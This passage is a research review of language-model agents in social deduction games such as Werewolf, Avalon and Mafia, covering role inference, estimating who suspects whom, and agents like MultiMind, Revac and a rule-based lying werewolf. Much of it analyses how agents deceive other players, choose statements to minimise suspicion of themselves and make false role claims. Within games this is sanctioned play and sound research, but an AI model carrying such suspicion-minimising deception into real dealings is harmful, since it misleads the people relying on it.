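Player 8's reasoning relied on there being exactly two werewolves, and some models fail to apply this kind of constraint. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) gives an example from Avalon, a related game in which hidden evil players sabotage missions. Two of five players are evil. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. Each failed mission included at least one evil player, so both evil players are among those four and Eve must be good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters missed this. The wrong answer shown in the paper gives each player a 50% chance of being evil, which implies an average of 2.5 evil players instead of two.

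One remedy is to keep the probabilities outside the language model. A separate program enforces the number of evil players and updates the probabilities from missions and votes. The language model reads the chat and outputs only whether suspicion of a player should go up, down or stay the same. Teams of good players using this method with GPT-4.1 won 75% of their games, compared with 43% for teams using the same model with a prompting method called ReCon. The program was also trained on records of over 100,000 games and chose votes by a fixed rule, so better arithmetic is only part of the explanation.

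Werewolf players must also decide whom to believe. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspects or accuses another, drawn from 200 seven-player games. They gave 40 configurations of open-weight models the game as a village-side player had seen it. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely village side) to +3 (surely werewolf), then read the message and reported how far its ratings moved.

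Stronger models were better at inferring roles from the game record. Before the message, the smallest models rated werewolves on average 0.80 points higher than villagers. The gap was about 1.3 points for models above 10 billion parameters and 2.01 in a preliminary test of six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

When the 40 configurations trusted the accuser, their suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was on the village side and by 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models accept trusted accusations without considering that the accuser may be deceptive. This seems too harsh, because the models can't see the accuser's role, and a Bayesian villager who trusted two accusers equally would also react equally to both. Any mistake may have come earlier, when the models decided to trust the werewolf.

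The smallest models became 0.56 points more trusting of a werewolf they already distrusted after it accused another player. Models with at least 30 billion parameters became 0.47 points more suspicious of the werewolf, and the frontier models became 0.87 points more suspicious. The frontier models also became less suspicious of the accused player.

### Choosing a strategy from role estimates

Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025), in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, tested whether agents can use their estimates of other players' roles in the eight-player game from *Werewolf Arena*. Each agent first writes down evidence about another player, then scores how likely that player is to be a werewolf, villager, Seer or Doctor, from 0 (absolutely not) to 4 (definitely). It uses the scores and the conversation to choose between two strategies. Under Support it agrees with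 likely allies and defends them, and under Attack it casts doubt on likely opponents. It chooses again each night after the special roles have acted, after each debate and after each vote.

Werewolf agents won most often with this method on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Villager agents also did best with it on GPT-4o-mini, but on Gemini they did better with the original *Werewolf Arena* prompts. Nakamori and colleagues then tested the two components separately, using GPT-4o-mini. Opposing agents always used the original prompts.

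| Components added to the agents | Village-side agents win | Werewolf agents win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 60% | 40% |
| Role scores only | 45% | 57% |
| Choice of strategy only | 80% | 52% |
| Both | 73% | 60% |

Werewolves won more often with role scores and villagers won less often, whether or not the agents also chose a strategy. Nakamori and colleagues suggest that werewolves benefit from estimating who the Seer is, while inaccurate scores mislead villagers. They measure accuracy as the score for a player's true role divided by the sum of that player's four scores. Villagers' accuracy on werewolves was about 0.30. A villager who knew only the roster would get 2/7, or 0.29, so the villagers' role scores contained almost no information about who the werewolves were.

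This explanation is plausible, but the win rates support it only weakly. With 30 games per setting, a 15-point difference has a standard error of about 13 points (own arithmetic). Two of the figures, 45% and 52%, can't come from 30 games.

Nakamori and colleagues also found that werewolves who chose to attack attracted little additional suspicion. This may be due more to timing than to skill, because the prompt recommends attacking when the agent's side already has credibility.

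### Whether beliefs drive votes

Gao and colleagues audited what agents do with beliefs about roles in 1,080 nine-player games played by the model deepseek-chat. Each game had three werewolves, three villagers, a Seer, a hunter who may shoot someone on dying, and a witch with a healing potion and a poison. An outside program, not the model, computes the beliefs from claims, votes, deaths and the player's private knowledge, and adds a summary to the agent's prompt.

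The program works in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something is true to the probability that it is false. Each event adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the type of event, which role it points to and how credible its source is. Adding 0.69 doubles the odds, which would raise a suspect's probability from 33% to 50%, for example. Gao and colleagues set the weights by hand and do not claim that the probabilities are calibrated.

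The top suspect was a werewolf in 68.6% of recorded decisions, but this figure includes decisions by werewolves, who know their partners. When only village-side agents received beliefs, the figure was 49.3%, compared with about 37.5% for a random pick. On average, the program gave real werewolves a probability only 4 percentage points higher than it gave innocent players. The village side's beliefs therefore rarely identified a clear suspect.

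When both sides received the program's beliefs, agents acted against the top suspect in only 20.7% of decisions. The figure was 37.0% when only the village side received them and 9.2% when only the werewolves did. Gao and colleagues treat the 20.7% as a sign that beliefs have little direct effect, but it includes decisions by werewolves, who have good reason not to vote for a partner at the top of their list. It therefore understates how often village-side agents acted against the top suspect. Some of those agents may have chosen the same suspect without the list, since they and the program see the same evidence.

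The village won more often when agents had beliefs. In 200 pairs of games with the same random seeds, its win rate rose from 20.5% without beliefs to 39.0% when both sides had them. It was 25.3% when only the village side had them and 31.3% when only the werewolves did. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the village wins more because its own members infer roles better. The prompt for agents without beliefs still included instructions for using them, which may have handicapped those agents. Gao and colleagues propose a test with shuffled beliefs, which would show whether the content of the beliefs matters.

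The witch's use of poison gives a clue to what changed. Witches without beliefs used it 29 times and killed 22 innocent players, while those with beliefs used it 11 times and killed 4. Each group poisoned seven werewolves, so the witches with beliefs made fewer bad guesses but found no more werewolves. Telling agents more forcefully to act on the top suspect raised how often they did so only from 25% to 28%, and didn't improve the village's win rate.

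The audit doesn't measure whether beliefs change what agents say. It also counts only exact matches with the top suspect, so it can miss a looser influence on votes. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) looks for such an influence in Werewolf by having models rate other players' trustworthiness and competence from their behaviour. These ratings predicted what agents did. Agents preferred to eliminate players who seemed malicious and competent, and witches tended to treat players with low trust ratings as threats. Trust was less strongly linked to whom agents protected.

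## Inferring whom the other players suspect

Werewolves already know everyone's side, so by day they most need to infer whom the other players suspect. Many researchers say their Werewolf studies test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, but few ask an agent what another player believes.

### Beliefs about roles and beliefs about beliefs

In Werewolf, role inference produces first-order beliefs, which are about a player's role, such as player 1's belief that player 3 is a werewolf. Suspicion inference produces second-order beliefs, which are about another player's beliefs, such as player 2's belief that player 1 suspects player 3.

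In the following made-up example, five players are alive and player 2 is the only werewolf left. Each row shows one villager's estimate of how likely each other player is to be the werewolf.

| Who suspects | Player 1 | Player 2 (werewolf) | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 | – | 10% | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Player 3 | 30% | 40% | – | 15% | 15% |
| Player 4 | 20% | 10% | 50% | – | 20% |
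| Player 5 | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | – |

A row holds one player's first-order beliefs. A column shows how the group regards one player, and a werewolf wants the values in its own column to be low. Nobody can see the table, so player 2 has to estimate it from what the others say and do. With a good estimate, player 2 could recognize that three villagers are ready to exile player 3 and that joining them is safe. If player 2 wrongly expects player 1 to accuse it, it may defend itself unprompted.

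*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes a game between a red and a blue team in which a move can expose a red player if blue knows what that player could see at the time, but may look harmless if blue doesn't. The paper's agents stop at second-order beliefs because earlier research found little benefit in deeper nesting.

In the accusation experiment by Yang and colleagues, the larger models became more suspicious of an accusing werewolf if they already distrusted it, but 0.43 points less suspicious if they trusted it. A werewolf could therefore benefit from knowing how much each player suspects it before accusing someone. Across all 40 configurations, a werewolf's direct accusation raised suspicion of the target by 0.74 points, compared with 0.30 for a hedged one. Suspicion of the werewolf fell by similar amounts, 0.34 points after a direct accusation and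 0.40 after a hedged one.

However, these are all listeners' first-order beliefs, and nobody asked the accuser to predict them. *WOLF* has the same gap. Its peers rate every speaker's statements, and these ratings would provide the correct answers for a test of suspicion inference, but the speakers never have to guess them.

### How MultiMind chooses what to say

*MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built around an estimate of the suspicion table. The agent plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short variant with one night and one day. In the paper's setup, one werewolf plays against a Seer and three other village-side players with special roles. The five players talk for three rounds and vote once, and the village wins if the werewolf gets the most votes or ties for the most.

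The agent prepares each statement in four steps:

1. A language model reduces the conversation to short records, such as "player 1 suspects player 3". There are seven possible acts: supporting a player, suspecting a player, or accusing a player of having one of the five roles.
2. A small neural network with 25 million parameters reads the records in order, together with labels for each speaker's facial expression and tone of voice. It outputs a suspicion table in which every row adds up to 100%.
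3. A search program adds a possible next statement to the records, has the network predict the new table, and totals the agent's own column. It repeats this for many candidates and keeps the one with the lowest total.
4. A language model puts the chosen acts into words.

In the table above, player 2's column adds up to 80%. If player 2 considers accusing player 3, the network might predict that player 3's suspicion of player 2 will rise from 40% to 50%, while the suspicions of players 1, 4 and 5 halve to 5%, 5% and 10%. The total would fall to 70%. If defending player 3 would raise the total to 95%, the program ranks the accusation higher.

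A candidate consists of one of 64 combinations of expression and tone, followed by up to three acts. That makes about 2.8 million candidates if order and repetition count (own arithmetic), and the agent normally runs only 500 rounds of search. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds candidates step by step and spends more time on promising beginnings. Once it has tried every option at a branching point, it follows the option *n* with the highest value of

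*Q*(*n*)/*N*(*n*) + 1.414 × √(ln *N*(parent)/*N*(*n*))

Here *N* is the number of visits and *Q* is the sum of the rewards from earlier visits, where the reward is the negative of the column total. The first term favours options that have led to low suspicion, and the second favours options the search has rarely tried.

This objective uses the suspicion predicted immediately after the agent's statement and ignores how the others might reply. The column total also predicts votes imperfectly. Four players at 20% each give the same total as one player at 80% and three at zero, but only the second case is likely to produce a vote against the agent. And the agent pursues the same goal in every role, so even when it plays for the village, it looks for words that clear itself rather than words that expose the werewolf.

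### The data behind the suspicion estimates

The network learnt from 5,000 games between agents running on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. After every speech, each agent named the players it suspected. One name counted as 100% suspicion, two names as 50% each, and no name as 20% for each of the five players. The training data therefore record whom an agent suspected but not how strongly.

Zhang and colleagues trained the network further on 184 recorded human games to prepare it for playing against people. Where the recordings lacked notes on what players intended, GPT-4o inferred the players' suspicions from the complete record of the game. In those cases, the network learnt to reproduce GPT-4o's inferences, which may have drawn on later events in the game.

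The network also uses only public statements and the labels for expression and tone, so a Seer who has seen the werewolf's card but said nothing looks like any other quiet player.

Zhang and colleagues report the network's validation loss, a measure of prediction error that is useful for comparing versions of the network. They don't report how often it correctly identifies a player's main suspect, so it is hard to judge how accurate its estimates are.

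### MultiMind's results as werewolf and as villager

The main evidence is therefore indirect and comes from wins and votes. In 400 games, Zhang and colleagues filled the five seats with agents chosen at random from MultiMind and four rivals, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One rival, ReAct, prompts the model to reason and then act, and the other three come from earlier work on the same game.

| Agent | Wins as werewolf | Votes received as werewolf | Wins on village side | Votes received on village side |
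| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiMind | 70.9% | 1.05 | 44.4% | 0.83 |
| LLM-instructed | 67.1% | 1.20 | 35.9% | 0.98 |
| RL-instructed | 57.5% | 1.32 | 37.2% | 0.83 |
| Belief | 59.1% | 1.44 | 35.6% | 0.97 |
| ReAct | 58.2% | 1.29 | 33.0% | 1.06 |

MultiMind did best in both roles, but its 4-point lead over the next-best agent as werewolf has a standard error of about 7 points (own calculation). Its 7-point lead on the village side is somewhat more certain, with a standard error of at least 4 points. The village-side gain occurred even though the agent only tried to clear itself. A plausible reason is that players are more likely to suspect the werewolf when they don't suspect an innocent player.

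Zhang and colleagues then varied the search and the source of the predictions. Each version played 50 games per side against ReAct.

| Version | Wins as werewolf | Wins on village side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search, 1,000 rounds | 84% | 50% |
| Tree search, 500 rounds | 84% | 48% |
| Tree search, 200 rounds | 76% | 26% |
| Tree search, 200 rounds, Gemini predicts the suspicions | 78% | 28% |
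| Breadth-first search, 500 candidates | 80% | 42% |
| Random candidates, 500 | 76% | 38% |
| Depth-first search, 500 candidates | 68% | 20% |

More search clearly helped the village side, whose win rate fell by 22 points when search was cut from 500 rounds to 200. The same cut lowered the werewolf's win rate by 8 points, which could easily be chance. The small network predicted suspicions about as well as Gemini and took 4.4 seconds per plan, compared with 634 for Gemini. Its practical advantage is that this speed allows more search.

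None of these versions scrambles the predicted suspicions while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged, so it is unclear how much of MultiMind's success comes from correctly inferring whom the other players suspect. Some of it might come from the search finding statements that sound innocent to almost anyone.

Removing either the expression or the tone labels increased the network's prediction error. Without these cues, MultiMind won slightly less often, but still won more than 60% of its games against each rival. Each win rate comes from 40 games, half of them played as werewolf, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the two halves separately. In games between agents, the agents choose their own labels, so a werewolf appears nervous only if it describes itself that way. Labels from video and sound could reveal something a human speaker wanted to hide, but the win-rate comparison didn't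 include people.

Eight volunteers also played ten games each against four randomly chosen agents. They gave MultiMind 0.19 votes per game, the RL-instructed agent 0.22 and ReAct 0.32. Random voting would give each agent 0.25. Each agent appeared about 64 times, so the difference between MultiMind and the RL-instructed agent is about two votes in total (own arithmetic). Across both sides, MultiMind won 42.2% of its games and the human players won 40.0%.

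### When a player wants to be suspected

MultiMind assumes that every player wants to draw little suspicion. The Jester in Mittal's *Triadic Werewolf* wants to draw a lot, because it wins alone if it is exiled. A werewolf who correctly sees that the group suspects player 7 therefore also has to work out whether player 7 wants to be suspected.

For each of three models, Mittal ran ten games without learning and ten with it. In the learning condition, the model summarised each game from the Jester's point of view and added any new lessons to a file, which only the Jester read in the next game. The last column below gives the share of games in which at least one werewolf voted for the Jester on the first day.

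| Model | Jester learns | Jester wins | Village wins | Werewolves win | Werewolf votes for Jester on day 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | yes | 70% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 40% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

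With the werewolves' help, the group exiled the Jester on the first day in 13 of GPT-4.1's 20 games, 6 of Llama's and 3 of DeepSeek's. Two werewolves voting independently and at random for anyone except their partner would pick the Jester in roughly a quarter of games (own arithmetic). DeepSeek's werewolves were close to that rate, and only GPT-4.1's voted for the Jester far more often. Werewolves who recognised the Jester should have done so much less often than chance.

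Learning seems to have helped the Jesters of DeepSeek and Llama win more games, mostly ones the village would otherwise have won. But Llama's Jester improved from one win in its first five games to three in the next five even without any lessons, so ten games per condition are too few to determine the size of the effect. The same player name was also the Jester in every game of the main runs. Mittal assigned the roles at random in a larger run with GPT-4.1. In that run, learning raised the Jester's win rate from 63% to 93%, and the share of games in which werewolves voted for the Jester on day one rose from 72% to 93%.

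Some of the lessons concern how other players would see the Jester. One from DeepSeek advised the Jester to look like a werewolf by voting against someone other than the main suspect, but to wait until the main suspect had been exiled, so as not to look like a villager. Mittal classed 15% of DeepSeek's lessons as "third-order" because they contrasted two such impressions, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 and none for Llama. Under the definition used here, these lessons still involve only second-order beliefs, since they compare two things others might believe about the Jester.

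### Misreading beliefs or misreading goals

Mittal blames the werewolves' votes on a failure to reason about several players' incentives. The failure does seem to be more about inferring players' goals than their beliefs. Peers' average suspicion of the Jester was between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for villagers and the Doctor. Werewolves looked as suspicious as the Jester, but a werewolf knows who its partner is and can rule that player out. It therefore knew that any other player who looked guilty was not a werewolf, which should have made it think of the Jester.

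Some of the evidence is weaker than Mittal suggests. The day-one vote would be strictly self-defeating, as Mittal calls it, only if the werewolf knew who the Jester was. A werewolf who thinks the suspect is probably a villager has a reason to join the majority. Killing the Jester at night, which Mittal counts as self-sabotage, prevents the Jester from winning, and the werewolves' only obvious loss is the chance to kill somebody else.

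By the third day, GPT-4.1's werewolves had stopped voting for the Jester, which Mittal describes as self-correction. But the games in which the group exiled the Jester on the first day had already ended, so the remaining games may have had less convincing Jesters.

The votes can't show whether the werewolves failed to recognise the Jester or recognised it and voted for it anyway. Asking the werewolves would help, and Mittal mentions direct questions about second-order beliefs as a possible addition.

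### Asking a werewolf who suspects it

To test this directly, researchers could privately ask a werewolf agent, after each public statement, to rate how suspicious each other player is of it. They would also privately ask those players to rate their own suspicion of that agent on the same scale. They would keep all the answers out of the game and score the agent's predictions against the players' ratings.

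A good test would report how well an agent ranks the other players by how much they suspect it, as well as the agent's average error. In the table at the start of this section, players 1, 3, 4 and 5 suspect player 2 at 10%, 40%, 10% and 20%. Suppose one agent in player 2's seat predicts 30% for everybody and another predicts 20%, 50%, 20% and 30%. Both overestimate by 10 points on average, but only the second recognizes that player 3 suspects it most. The test should also include a simple baseline, such as assuming that only players who have publicly accused the werewolf suspect it.

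*Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) ran an early version of this test in a related game. Three players receive the same word and a fourth, the spy, receives a similar one, such as "GPT" instead of "BERT". Nobody tells the spy its role. Players describe their words and then vote out a suspected spy. Before the first vote, the tested model guessed which word and identity the other players would assign to it. The researchers compared this with what the other players, all GPT-3.5-Turbo, guessed about it.

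| Tested model | Correct about its own identity | Correct about the others' identities | Correct about which identity others assign to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-Davinci-002 | 20% | 72% | 47% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 14% | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23% | 77% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 72% | 67% |

GPT-4 scored highest on the second-order question, at 67%. That is probably better than always predicting "they think I'm an ordinary player", which might be right around half the time, since the spy received about 1.3 to 1.5 of three possible votes per round (own arithmetic). The first-order scores carry little information. A model that wrongly thinks somebody else is the spy still gets two of the three others right, which by itself accounts for scores of 71–74%.

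The bigger problem with comparing this to Werewolf is that the spies usually didn't know they were spies, so when they predicted how others saw them, they mostly didn't know they had anything to hide.

In *MafiaScope*, Karpov (2026) directly tested whether agents could tell who suspected them, using 32 seven-player games of Mafia between DeepSeek agents. After every public statement, the program put private questions to a temporary copy of each agent's conversation, so the answers never reached the game. Each agent said who it thought suspected it. A player counted as suspecting the agent if that player's report at the same point named the agent as mafia with enough confidence.

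Agents predicted suspicion 1.53 times as often as it occurred. The ratio was 1.84 for innocent players and 1.08, close to correct, for the mafia. Karpov compares the overall result to the spotlight effect in people, who tend to overestimate how much others notice them. The ratio was similar in 74 games with GPT-4o-mini (1.62) and higher in another batch of 30 DeepSeek games (2.63).

The ratios don't establish that the mafia are better at inferring suspicion. They compare totals, so an agent that expects suspicion from two players and gets it from two others scores a perfect 1.0. The mafia may also have scored well because players suspected them more often. If every agent predicted suspicion 30% of the time, while players actually suspected innocents 16% of the time and mafia 28% of the time, the ratios would be about 1.9 and 1.1 even with no difference in skill (own arithmetic). Karpov also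 notes that the mafia's questions came with different input. The program couldn't read about a third of all the private answers, and the mafia won 31 of the 32 games, so they had little trouble hiding in these games.

The private reports are somewhat related to behaviour, since innocent players cast 65% of their votes for the top suspect in their latest ranking, compared with 27% expected by chance. But the reports are unstable, and an agent's top suspect changed from one ranking to the next 49% of the time. When Karpov asked agents the same question five times at each of nine fixed points in the games, 42 of 90 pairs of answers named different top suspects, and most of these disagreements occurred during introductions and at night. Some changes in suspicion may therefore be noise from repeating the question, which even a werewolf with perfect insight into the other players couldn't predict.

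## Agents that retrieve past games and reflect before speaking

MultiMind prepares each statement with a trained network and a search program, but an agent can also prepare with text alone. It writes notes on the game and looks up what players said in similar situations in earlier games before it speaks. Work on such agents began in 2023 with *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, in which Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play all seven seats of a game with two werewolves, two villagers, a Seer, a guard and a witch. Later agents still follow the same basic plan, though GPT-3.5 is long obsolete.

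### One turn of the 2023 agent

The whole conversation didn't fit into GPT-3.5's input, so the agent had to select what to take into account. It prepares each statement in six steps:

1. The program copies the 15 most recent messages into the prompt.
2. It scores all messages by fixed rules and adds the highest-scoring ones. The message that tells the agent its own role gets 5 points, an elimination 4, a revealed or guessed role 3, the use of a potion 2 and anything else 1.
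3. The model picks five questions from a list of nine for its role and adds two of its own. For each question, a search finds related messages from earlier in the game, and the model answers from those.
4. The model writes a reflection, a short summary of the situation from its own point of view.
5. The program finds similar reflections from earlier games, and the model condenses what players said in those situations into a one-sentence suggestion.
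6. The model reasons step by step in private and then says at most two sentences to the group.

The set questions help agents both hide their own roles and infer those of others. Villagers can ask themselves who is most likely to be a werewolf and whether to trust a player who claims to be the Seer, while werewolves can ask who the Seer might be. Every role's list also includes questions about what would happen if the agent revealed its role and whether the other players already know it. Answering the last question is a crude form of suspicion inference, because the agent gives one answer for the whole group instead of an estimate for each player.

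### How the agent scores and retrieves experience

After each game, the program stores every player's daily reflections and statements together with a score. In a game that lasted *T* days, the score is

- 1,000 − *T* for everything a winner said, and
- *T* for everything a loser said.

After a five-day game, winners' statements get 995 points and losers' statements get 5. Quicker wins and slower defeats score higher, but a winner's blunders get the same score as that player's good statements in the same game.

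In a new game, the program converts the agent's current reflection and the stored ones into vectors, then keeps up to 50 stored reflections whose cosine similarity to the current one is above 0.85. It takes the lowest-scoring statement from these as a bad example and several statements with scores near the median as probably good ones. The model then describes what the good examples did that the bad one didn't.

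Xu and colleagues chose the median because statements near it were good more often in preliminary tests. But scores lie close to either 0 or 1,000, so the median falls in whichever group is larger. If 30 of 50 retrieved statements came from losers, the statements chosen as good examples would also come from losers. *WereWolf-Plus* (2025) uses the same scoring rule but retrieves the highest-scoring examples, and only when agents vote.

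The suggestions contain little about hiding or inferring roles. According to the model's prompt, the examples differ mainly in whether a player acted (by voting, protecting someone or using a potion) or passed. One resulting suggestion was to vote to kill someone based on observation and analysis, which doesn't help a villager decide whom to suspect.

Such advice could still help, because these agents were so passive that a village of them might win more often just by voting more. In one complete game printed in the paper, six of seven players passed in the first vote, including the Seer, who already knew that player 2 was a werewolf. The Seer named player 2 on the second day, but nobody else voted against player 2.

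### Whether experience helped

Xu and colleagues built pools of experience from 10, 20, 30 and 40 games and gave them only to the village side. They then ran 50 games with each pool and compared them with games without experience:

| Games in the pool | Village win rate | Length of games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or 20 | clearly higher | longer |
| 30 | little change | clearly longer |
| 40 | slightly higher | shorter |

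More experience therefore didn't steadily improve results. The difference between two win rates from 50 games each has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points (own arithmetic), so some of these changes may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues blame the simple scores and prompts, which give the agents only sparse and indirect guidance.

The werewolves got no experience and were meant to serve as a fixed baseline. But their behaviour changed too, and they disguised themselves more often than in games where neither side had experience. Their model and instructions were the same in both cases, so they were probably reacting to what the village side now said.

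Xu and colleagues tested the agent's other components by removing one at a time and having people judge whether 50 of the resulting statements were reasonable. The full agent did best. Unreasonable statements included invented facts and forgotten roles, so the test shows that the components help an agent keep track of the game, but it doesn't measure role concealment or role inference. Some of the paper's examples are also debatable. Without step-by-step reasoning, a witch saved the poison until there was better evidence, which the paper treats as weaker play. But in the games of Gao and colleagues, witches without role beliefs mostly killed innocent players when they used the poison.

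A later study, *EvolveMAS* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), gave the werewolves experience from past games as well. It pairs each playing agent with a second agent that keeps the player's memory. During a game, the second agent records events, general observations and what matters next. After the game, the playing agent writes down strategies and profiles of the other players for later games. Wu and colleagues tested this in One Night Ultimate Werewolf with a mixed group of five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave the memory to one side at a time.

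As werewolves, agents with this memory succeeded at deception in 70% of 100 games, compared with 42% for agents that managed their own memory. On the village side they won 62%, compared with 58%. Both differences have a standard error of about 7 points (own arithmetic), so the gain for werewolves is clear, but the gain for villagers may be due to chance. These figures don't show how much better notes within a game helped and how much lessons carried over between games did. The same models played throughout, so the werewolves may have learnt to fool these particular opponents.

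### Whether the strategies emerged on their own

The best-known claim in the 2023 paper is that trust, confrontation, camouflage and leadership emerged without anyone programming them. The claim is weak for some of these behaviours. Confrontation includes werewolves attacking at night and the guard protecting a likely victim, which is what these roles are supposed to do under the rules. One example of leadership is a werewolf urging the Seer to say who the werewolves are, but the werewolf's list of questions already included one about which player might be the Seer.

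Xu and colleagues tracked trust by marking which players' statements showed trust in which other players, and they did not count simple agreement. Trust grew over five days in both of the games they present. It grew more, and was more often mutual, in the game where agents drew on experience from past games, but one game of each kind can't establish that experience was the reason.

Camouflage is the behaviour closest to concealment. Xu and colleagues define it as hiding one's identity or misleading others, and say that merely keeping quiet about one's role doesn't count. A werewolf who says "As a villager, I have nothing to share now" is using camouflage. So is a Seer who poses as a villager, or who knows from a check that player 1 is a werewolf but invents another reason for suspecting that player.

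The paper reports the average number of acts of camouflage for each side, but not who counted them or how well different people agreed. Agreement matters because camouflage is hard to tell from error. A villager who claims to have verified another player's role counts as hallucinating, since villagers have no such power, while a player who invents an event to accuse someone counts as camouflaged. Xu and colleagues argue that camouflage is deliberate because a werewolf who has just posed as a villager can give a strategic reason when asked, but a model could also produce a good reason for a slip after the fact. The count also measures only how often agents disguised themselves, not whether anyone believed them.

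The prompts could explain much of this behaviour. Xu and colleagues write that they gave agents no tips about these strategies when studying them. But the full prompt in the appendix includes the instruction to "be careful not to reveal your own role casually unless you're cheating other players". The set questions mention the consequences of revealing one's role, and the moderator tells players before each speech to decide whether to reveal their identity. The prompts don't instruct a werewolf to say "as a villager", but they do suggest that it should hide its role and may deceive other players.

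To test whether the behaviour came from the model's training data, Xu and colleagues gave the roles other names, such as "pretty girl" for the werewolf. They report that similar strategies still appeared, but give no counts. The result suggests that the model can deceive without the word "werewolf" in the prompt. The behaviour could still have come from training data, because the night kills, checks and votes stayed the same, and GPT-3.5 was probably trained on many descriptions of games with these rules. A stronger test would remove the hints about secrecy and count false role claims in an unfamiliar game with the same incentives.

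### Overriding the model with rules

Other researchers wrote some of their agent's lies in advance. *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama, 2024) describes an agent for five-player games with two villagers, a Seer, one werewolf and a "possessed" player, who is human but wants the werewolf to win. In the paper's example, the Seer exposes a werewolf played by the unmodified language model, which merely denies being one and asks the other players to believe it.

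A bare denial is a poor defence in this game. Nobody dies before the first discussion, so the other players have good reason to believe a Seer claim if nobody else claims the role.

Before speaking, the agent therefore calls the model once to draft a statement and once to extract from the conversation who intends to vote for whom and what results any Seer has announced. A program then checks for 14 situations and, where necessary, replaces the draft with a prewritten sentence. If a lone Seer has correctly exposed the agent as the werewolf, for example, the agent instead claims to be the real Seer and to have found that the accuser is a werewolf. Another rule ends the agent's part in the discussion once all the other players have shown how they will vote.

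The counter-claim helps conceal a role. The extraction step collects evidence that could also help a villager, but the program uses it to choose sentences and doesn't estimate anyone's role.

Ten volunteers, most of them from the researchers' own laboratories, compared the agent's statements with those of the unmodified model without knowing which was which. In two situations where the Seer had exposed the speaker, they rated how deceptive the reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. The unmodified model averaged 1.95 and the agent 4.00. These scores are readers' impressions of two replies, and Sato and colleagues don't report whether the lie saved werewolves from exile. Opponents who meet the agent repeatedly could also learn to recognise its fixed response.

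Even with the rules, the agent contradicted itself about once every five games. Sato and colleagues expect hand-written rules to become impractical with more players and suggest reinforcement learning instead. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses among actions proposed by a language model.

### Revac's graph of accusations

In *Revac*, Arya, Anish and Ranjan (2026) describe an agent that won the open division of a Mafia contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. In its first version, a reviewer wrote a private analysis with probabilities for each player's role, and a second call to the model turned that analysis into a statement or vote. Nakamori and colleagues also had agents estimate roles before acting, but their agents used the estimates to choose between attacking and supporting.

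A later version added a memory with a profile of each player and a graph of their interactions, in which accusations and votes against a player are negative links and defences are positive ones. Two players who keep defending each other may be partners, and a player with many negative links may soon be exiled. The graph therefore helps agents infer roles and, more loosely, who is under suspicion.

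In one game, player 0 claimed to be the Detective (the contest's version of the Seer) and accused player 3, who made the same claim and accused player 0. Player 4 then claimed to be the Doctor and to have protected player 3, while player 5 claimed to be the real Doctor. Revac noticed that player 4's claim helped player 3 and correctly concluded that the two were partners.

The final version also chooses a tone for each statement, such as aggressive, withdrawn or sceptical. Agents can use tone to hide their roles as well as to persuade. For example, a mafia agent under suspicion can sound confused and protest that it is "just a normal villager", and a villager can press a silent player to claim a role.

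Arya and colleagues tested the agent's reasoning on 13 selected game situations. These are the average shares of players whose roles it identified correctly:

| Model | Two stages only | With memory | With memory and tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (low reasoning effort) | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62% | 74% | 89% |
| Kimi K2 | 78% | 82% | 80% |

All three models did better with memory. But the largest gain, 15 points for GPT-5-mini, came with the version that added tone selection. Tone selection happens after the analysis, so it shouldn't improve it. Either that version contained other changes, or scores on 13 cases vary by chance about as much as the gains from memory. Arya and colleagues call the benchmark a snapshot rather than a statistically robust measure.

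There is no comparable test of role concealment. Revac's contest rating was 13.9, against 7.8 for the runner-up, but it combines mafia and village games and doesn't isolate the effect of any module. In experiments by Li and colleagues, friendlier or blunter wording barely affected trust. This might suggest that Revac's tone selector adds little, but the evidence is inconclusive because Revac's tones also change what the agent says. In the example, the confused mafia member makes a false role claim, and the aggressive villager issues an ultimatum.

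### Deciding whether to speak at all

All these agents speak when their turn comes. In *Beyond What to Say*, Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) let an agent decide whether to speak, because an unnecessary remark can expose a player but too much silence looks suspicious. Their agent, which runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, played under contest rules that allow four statements a day. It works out what it might say first, whereas agents in *Werewolf Arena* bid for turns before drafting a statement.

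Each new message, or ten seconds of silence, sets off the following steps:

1. The agent retrieves up to three relevant memories, including thoughts it had when somebody said something similar.
2. It writes one quick reaction and three more considered thoughts about what to say or ask.
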